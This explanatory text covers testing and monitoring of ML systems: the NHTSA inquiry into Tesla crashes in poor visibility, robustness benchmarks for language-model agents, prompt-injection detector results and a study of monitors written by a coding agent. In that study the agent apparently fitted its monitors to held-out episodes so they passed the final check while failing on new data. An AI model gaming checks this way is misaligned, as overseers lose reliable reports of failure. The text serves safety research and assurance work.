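| New threshold | Robustness results for the model | Joint test, and the effect of more or fewer fallbacks | The model's answers are the same, but different ones get through |
| Wider operating domain | Results for the old conditions | Robustness, joint and fallback tests in the new conditions | Good results in the old conditions are no evidence for the new ones |

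After any of these changes, the developers also have to recalculate the estimated rate of unnoticed failures. Widening the domain changes this estimate even if the system performs as well as before throughout the old domain, because the conditions now occur in different proportions.

A new threshold is the easiest change to check. If the developers have saved the model's answers and the detector's scores, they can recount missed errors and false alarms without running either component again. They should do this on inputs they did not use to choose the new threshold.

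A new camera is the most expensive change, and it can invalidate the old results even if its resolution is the same. Developers can check this by mounting both cameras on one car and comparing the answers and scores for the same scenes. Large differences would show that the old results no longer apply. Even if the differences are small in clear air, the new camera might still perform worse in fog or glare.

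### Tesla's crashes in reduced visibility

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026, the investigation moved to a more detailed stage, called an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The documents contain several kinds of statement, which carry different weight:

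| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| In the crashes reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact | NHTSA's observation from the crash review |
| In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | NHTSA's observation from Tesla's material |
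| The original and updated versions of the detection system fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers appropriately | A concern that NHTSA is investigating, not a finding of a defect |
| The update might have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's own analysis |
| A new way of processing camera signals eliminates the loss of performance in glare | Tesla's public claim |

The second observation is of crashes in which both components failed. The driving system did not track the vehicle ahead, and the detector either missed the poor visibility or warned the driver too late.

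The case also shows how hard it can be to learn from a system in use. According to NHTSA, Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began developing the update the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it, so nobody outside the company could compare crashes before and after the update.

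NHTSA suspects under-reporting because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with the system engaged. A small number of known crashes is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe in poor visibility.

Tesla's estimate for the update is also uncertain, because it covers only nine crashes and an update that "may have affected" a crash would not necessarily have prevented it. A stronger test would replay the camera recordings from each crash through the new version and measure how many seconds of warning the driver would have had. Tesla would also need to replay ordinary drives, including some in glare and fog that ended safely, because drivers may learn to ignore a system that warns too often.

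In its first request for information, NHTSA wrote that drivers in these crashes may not have known they were responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use the system. If so, a written operating domain that excludes fog gives little protection, because the driver who has to apply it does not know about it.

NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related, as well as the updated system's ability to detect poor visibility. Tesla's answers to the next set of questions were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company more time to answer some of them.

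## Applying the process to language models and agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. It calls a tool, then uses the result to choose its next action. A shop might use an agent that reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy, and then issues or refuses the refund. The agent's developers can follow the same seven steps as for the car in fog, but text and tools make several of them harder.

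### Limits, reference data and correct answers

Customers' messages can be about anything, and they can't be placed on a single scale the way foggy pictures can be ranked by visibility in metres. It is easier to limit what the agent may do, for example to refunds of up to €200 on orders less than 60 days old. Ordinary software can check these limits without relying on the model, but the limits don't restrict what a message contains.

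Developers who buy access to a model often don't know what its maker trained it on, so they can't measure how far an input is from the training data. They can instead compare the input with their own records of normal use. Published test questions may also have been in the training data, which would make the model's scores on them misleadingly high.

Unlike a picture of a lorry, which has one correct label, a customer's question has many acceptable answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring, which rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. The variation shrank substantially when another language model judged the answers. A judge model makes mistakes too, so developers should compare a sample of its judgements with people's. For the refund agent,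 they can check directly whether the right amount reached the right customer and nothing else changed.

An agent's early error can also alter its later inputs. If the refund agent misreads the order number, every later tool result will concern the wrong order. Each result looks ordinary, so a detector that checks them one at a time may flag none of them. Developers therefore have to test whole tasks. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time completes only 82% of tasks, if its errors are independent and it never recovers from one.

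The fallback also needs testing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that robots have no universally safe way to stop, since a robot carrying a load may drop it. Similarly, an agent that stops after paying a refund but before recording it may cause a second payment.

### Robustness tests that keep the task fixed

A robustness test for an agent changes how the task appears but not what a correct result would be:

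| Change | Example for the refund agent | What to check before using the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I want my money back" becomes "please reimburse me" | The customer still asks for the same thing |
| Format | The request arrives inside a forwarded email | The email adds no new request |
| Language | The request arrives in German | Amounts, dates and negations are still correct |
| Tool results | The order system returns an error or half a record | The agent can still finish, or asking or stopping is the correct response |

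*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested changes of wording by having a language model paraphrase each question five times, with instructions to keep the meaning and avoid negations. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points on ARC, a set of school science questions, though it also turned some wrong answers into right ones.

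Developers can measure the severity of tool failures by the share of calls that fail. When *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejected 10% of tool calls at random, performance fell noticeably, and it fell further at 30%. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten groups of tasks. Tool failures lowered performance in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. Some of these tests left the agent with no working tool, so they also tested whether it recognised this and stopped.

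In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered four things an agent relies on: the user's request, written procedures, information carried over from earlier, and tool descriptions. For each, they removed something, added something irrelevant or inserted an error, which gave 12 kinds of change. They tested ten models on 25 professional tasks in fields such as banking and law, and on 25 tasks that use ordinary software. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

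| Model | Professional, original | Professional, altered | Software, original | Software, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score on the original professional tasks, and its score fell the most when the tasks were altered. Kimi-K3's score barely fell, but it had the lowest original score of the ten. On the software tasks, removing information from the user's request was by far the most harmful change. On the professional tasks, several changes to procedures and additions of irrelevant material were the most harmful, all to about the same degree. A developer therefore can't assume that results from one kind of work apply to another.

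In a closer study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. A tool with a false description still runs, so no error message reveals the problem. Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original, and found that it usually accepted the altered information.

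These tests have weaknesses. One language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made the changes and another checked that each task was still solvable, so some invalid tests may remain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the ten models tested. When a change removed essential information, the agent had to ask the user for it, so part of the loss came from agents failing to ask.

To repair a failure, developers need to know where it began. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) records both the visible error and the earliest step that went wrong. For example, if the refund agent sends the wrong amount, it may have misread the request, or it may have wrongly chosen the gift-card tool and filled in its fields correctly. Across seven models, changes to what a tool returned caused the most trouble. The benchmark covers only single tool calls, so it can't trace an error through a long task.

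### What "anomalous" means for text and actions

A detector for a language model or an agent can read four kinds of data:

| What the detector reads | What counts as anomalous | An error it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text unlike normal requests, or similar to known attacks | A wrong answer to an ordinary request |
| Internal activations | Values far from those recorded on inputs the model handled correctly | An error that produces normal values |
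| Output | Low probability for the chosen answer, or disagreement between repeated answers | A confident mistake |
| Sequence of actions | Counts, order or results of actions outside their usual range | A failure in something nobody recorded |

Activation detectors can use the same distance measures for text as for images, but a language model computes activations for every token, so developers have to choose a token as well as a layer. Krumpl and colleagues ranked detectors on image networks, and their rankings may not hold for text.

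Output probabilities are harder to interpret for free text than for labels, because different wordings can mean the same thing. Suppose a model is asked whether an item can be returned, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "You can return it" 0.35 and "No" 0.25. The highest probability is only 0.40, but the first two answers mean the same thing and together have a probability of 0.75. Developers can instead sample several answers and count how many agree in meaning.

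Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, calibrated a small language model, Llama-8B-Instruct, on exam questions using only the probabilities of the four answer letters. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.090 on held-out questions. For an image classifier, calibration reduced the gap from 0.262 to 0.030. In both cases, more confident answers were more often right, which a detector needs. The held-out questions were the same kind as the calibration questions, so the result doesn't show how reliable the model's confidence is on unfamiliar ones.

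### An input detector in new domains

A prompt injection is text that tries to override a system's instructions. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors that read each prompt and block suspected injections. One of them, based on the small language model DistilBERT, gave these results on 250 injections and 250 harmless prompts from each of four domains:

| Domain | Injections caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
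|---|---|---|
| Medical | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Legal | 99.2% | 25.4% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% |

The F1 score for all four domains together was 0.889, but the detector missed more than half of the injections in code and blocked a quarter of the harmless legal prompts. The legal figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points over five training runs. But a simpler detector based on word frequencies also blocked 25.2% of the harmless legal prompts, although it caught 91.6% of the injections in code.

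Shire and Kim also tried to reduce false alarms on harmless prompts about security by retraining their best detector with 419 extra examples of such prompts. The false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. Testing only on their own prompts would have made the retraining look much more effective than it was.

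If one prompt in a thousand is an injection, only about 7% of this detector's alarms would be right.

The detectors in this study learned from labelled injections and harmless prompts, so the results are little evidence about detectors that flag any unfamiliar text. The tests used single English prompts and attacks that did not adapt to the detector. An assurance case also needs tests against informed attackers. The study measured the detectors alone, so it doesn't show how often a missed injection would have changed a model's behaviour.

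### Monitors for self-improving agents

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied agents that write a program for a task and improve it by running it and correcting its failures. The finished program then runs without the agent, and a monitor has to call the agent back if something goes wrong.

In one experiment, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote 40 programs that play the arcade game Seaquest. The researchers changed the game in 25 ways, for example by making the divers swim away from the player's submarine. In 295 of the 1,000 combinations of program and change, the program scored less than half its usual result, which counted as a failure. Codex also wrote a monitor for each program, with different instructions:

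| Instruction | Failures missed | Ordinary episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a monitor | 25% | 0.8% |
| Record every kind of object and the range of every number | 0% | 99.8% |
| The same, and check the ranges on normal episodes kept aside | 0% | 99.6% |

The broader instruction made the monitors useless, because they raised an alarm in almost every ordinary episode. They probably did so because they checked too many quantities against too few examples. Codex could record at most ten ordinary episodes. A new value falls outside the range of ten earlier ones about 2 times in 11, so a monitor that checks 30 independent quantities would raise an alarm in 99.8% of ordinary episodes.

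Holding out some episodes for a final test did not help. Each monitor raised no alarms in Codex's final test, which usually had about six episodes, but then raised alarms in at least 90% of new episodes. At that rate, six independent episodes would almost never all pass without an alarm, so Codex had probably adjusted the monitors to fit the held-out episodes.

The monitors from the plain request did much better than chance. They caught about 221 of the 295 failures and raised false alarms in about 56 of the 705 combinations in which the program still worked. The same number of alarms raised at random would have caught about 82 failures. A general monitor, built from 20 normal episodes per program, missed 3% of the failures and raised alarms in 3% of ordinary episodes. But it raised alarms in 73% of the combinations in which the game had changed and the program still worked, because it detects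 change rather than failure.

A simple rule may be enough if a program has access to its own results. In Seaquest, an alarm that went off whenever the score fell below half its usual value missed 7% of the failures in the 20 programs for which the researchers reported its results.

In another task, the programs compiled a daily report from several apps and had no way to see whether the report was correct. The checks that Codex built into these programs missed 95% of the failures. Cao and colleagues then told Codex that only these checks would call it back if the program failed. Its new checks missed none of the failures and raised no alarms on normal days. The new checks compared independent ways of obtaining the same information, much as an engineer can check that a motor's three currents add up to zero. Three other models still missed 84% to 100% of the failures after the same explanation.

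Five of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in Seaquest, so the evidence is narrower than the total suggests. The monitored systems were also fixed programs, not language models. An agent that chooses each action with a language model may act differently on every run, which would widen its range of normal behavior and make its failures harder to detect.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

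The evidence for language models and agents is strongest for robustness testing and weakest for estimating failures in use:

| Step | Evidence for language models and agents |
|---|---|
| Set the limits | Software can enforce limits on tools and amounts, but limits on the content of messages are hard to measure |
| Test the model | Good: several studies measured losses under controlled changes |
| Derive the detector's targets | Weak: one experiment gave monitor authors examples of failures |
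| Test both together | Good for programs that an agent wrote, but extrapolated for language models themselves |
| Estimate unnoticed failures | Extrapolated: the formula still applies, but these studies did not measure how often each condition occurs in use |
| Write the assurance case | Extrapolated: the argument has the same structure, with less evidence for the detector and the fallback |
| Keep the evidence valid | Partly shown: monitors can detect some changes, but the tests used simulated ones |

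In the experiment on targets, Cao and colleagues showed each monitor's author up to three recorded failures of its own program. The share of missed failures fell from 28% to 19% under other changes the author had not seen. If three interrupted sessions are counted as monitors that never raise an alarm, the improvement is only 4 points and could be due to chance.

For language models, the main gap is a joint test of the model and its detector. Xu and colleagues tested models without a detector, while Shire and Kim tested only detectors. The refund agent's developers would have to run their altered tasks with the detector switched on and count the failed tasks for which it raised no alarm.

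The developers would also need many more tasks than these studies used. Each model in *AgentPerturb* completed 300 altered runs per benchmark, but these came from only 25 tasks. If each task counts as one independent test, even a perfect result would show only, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails on less than about 11% of similar tasks. They would also have to start again whenever the model's maker replaced it with a new version.
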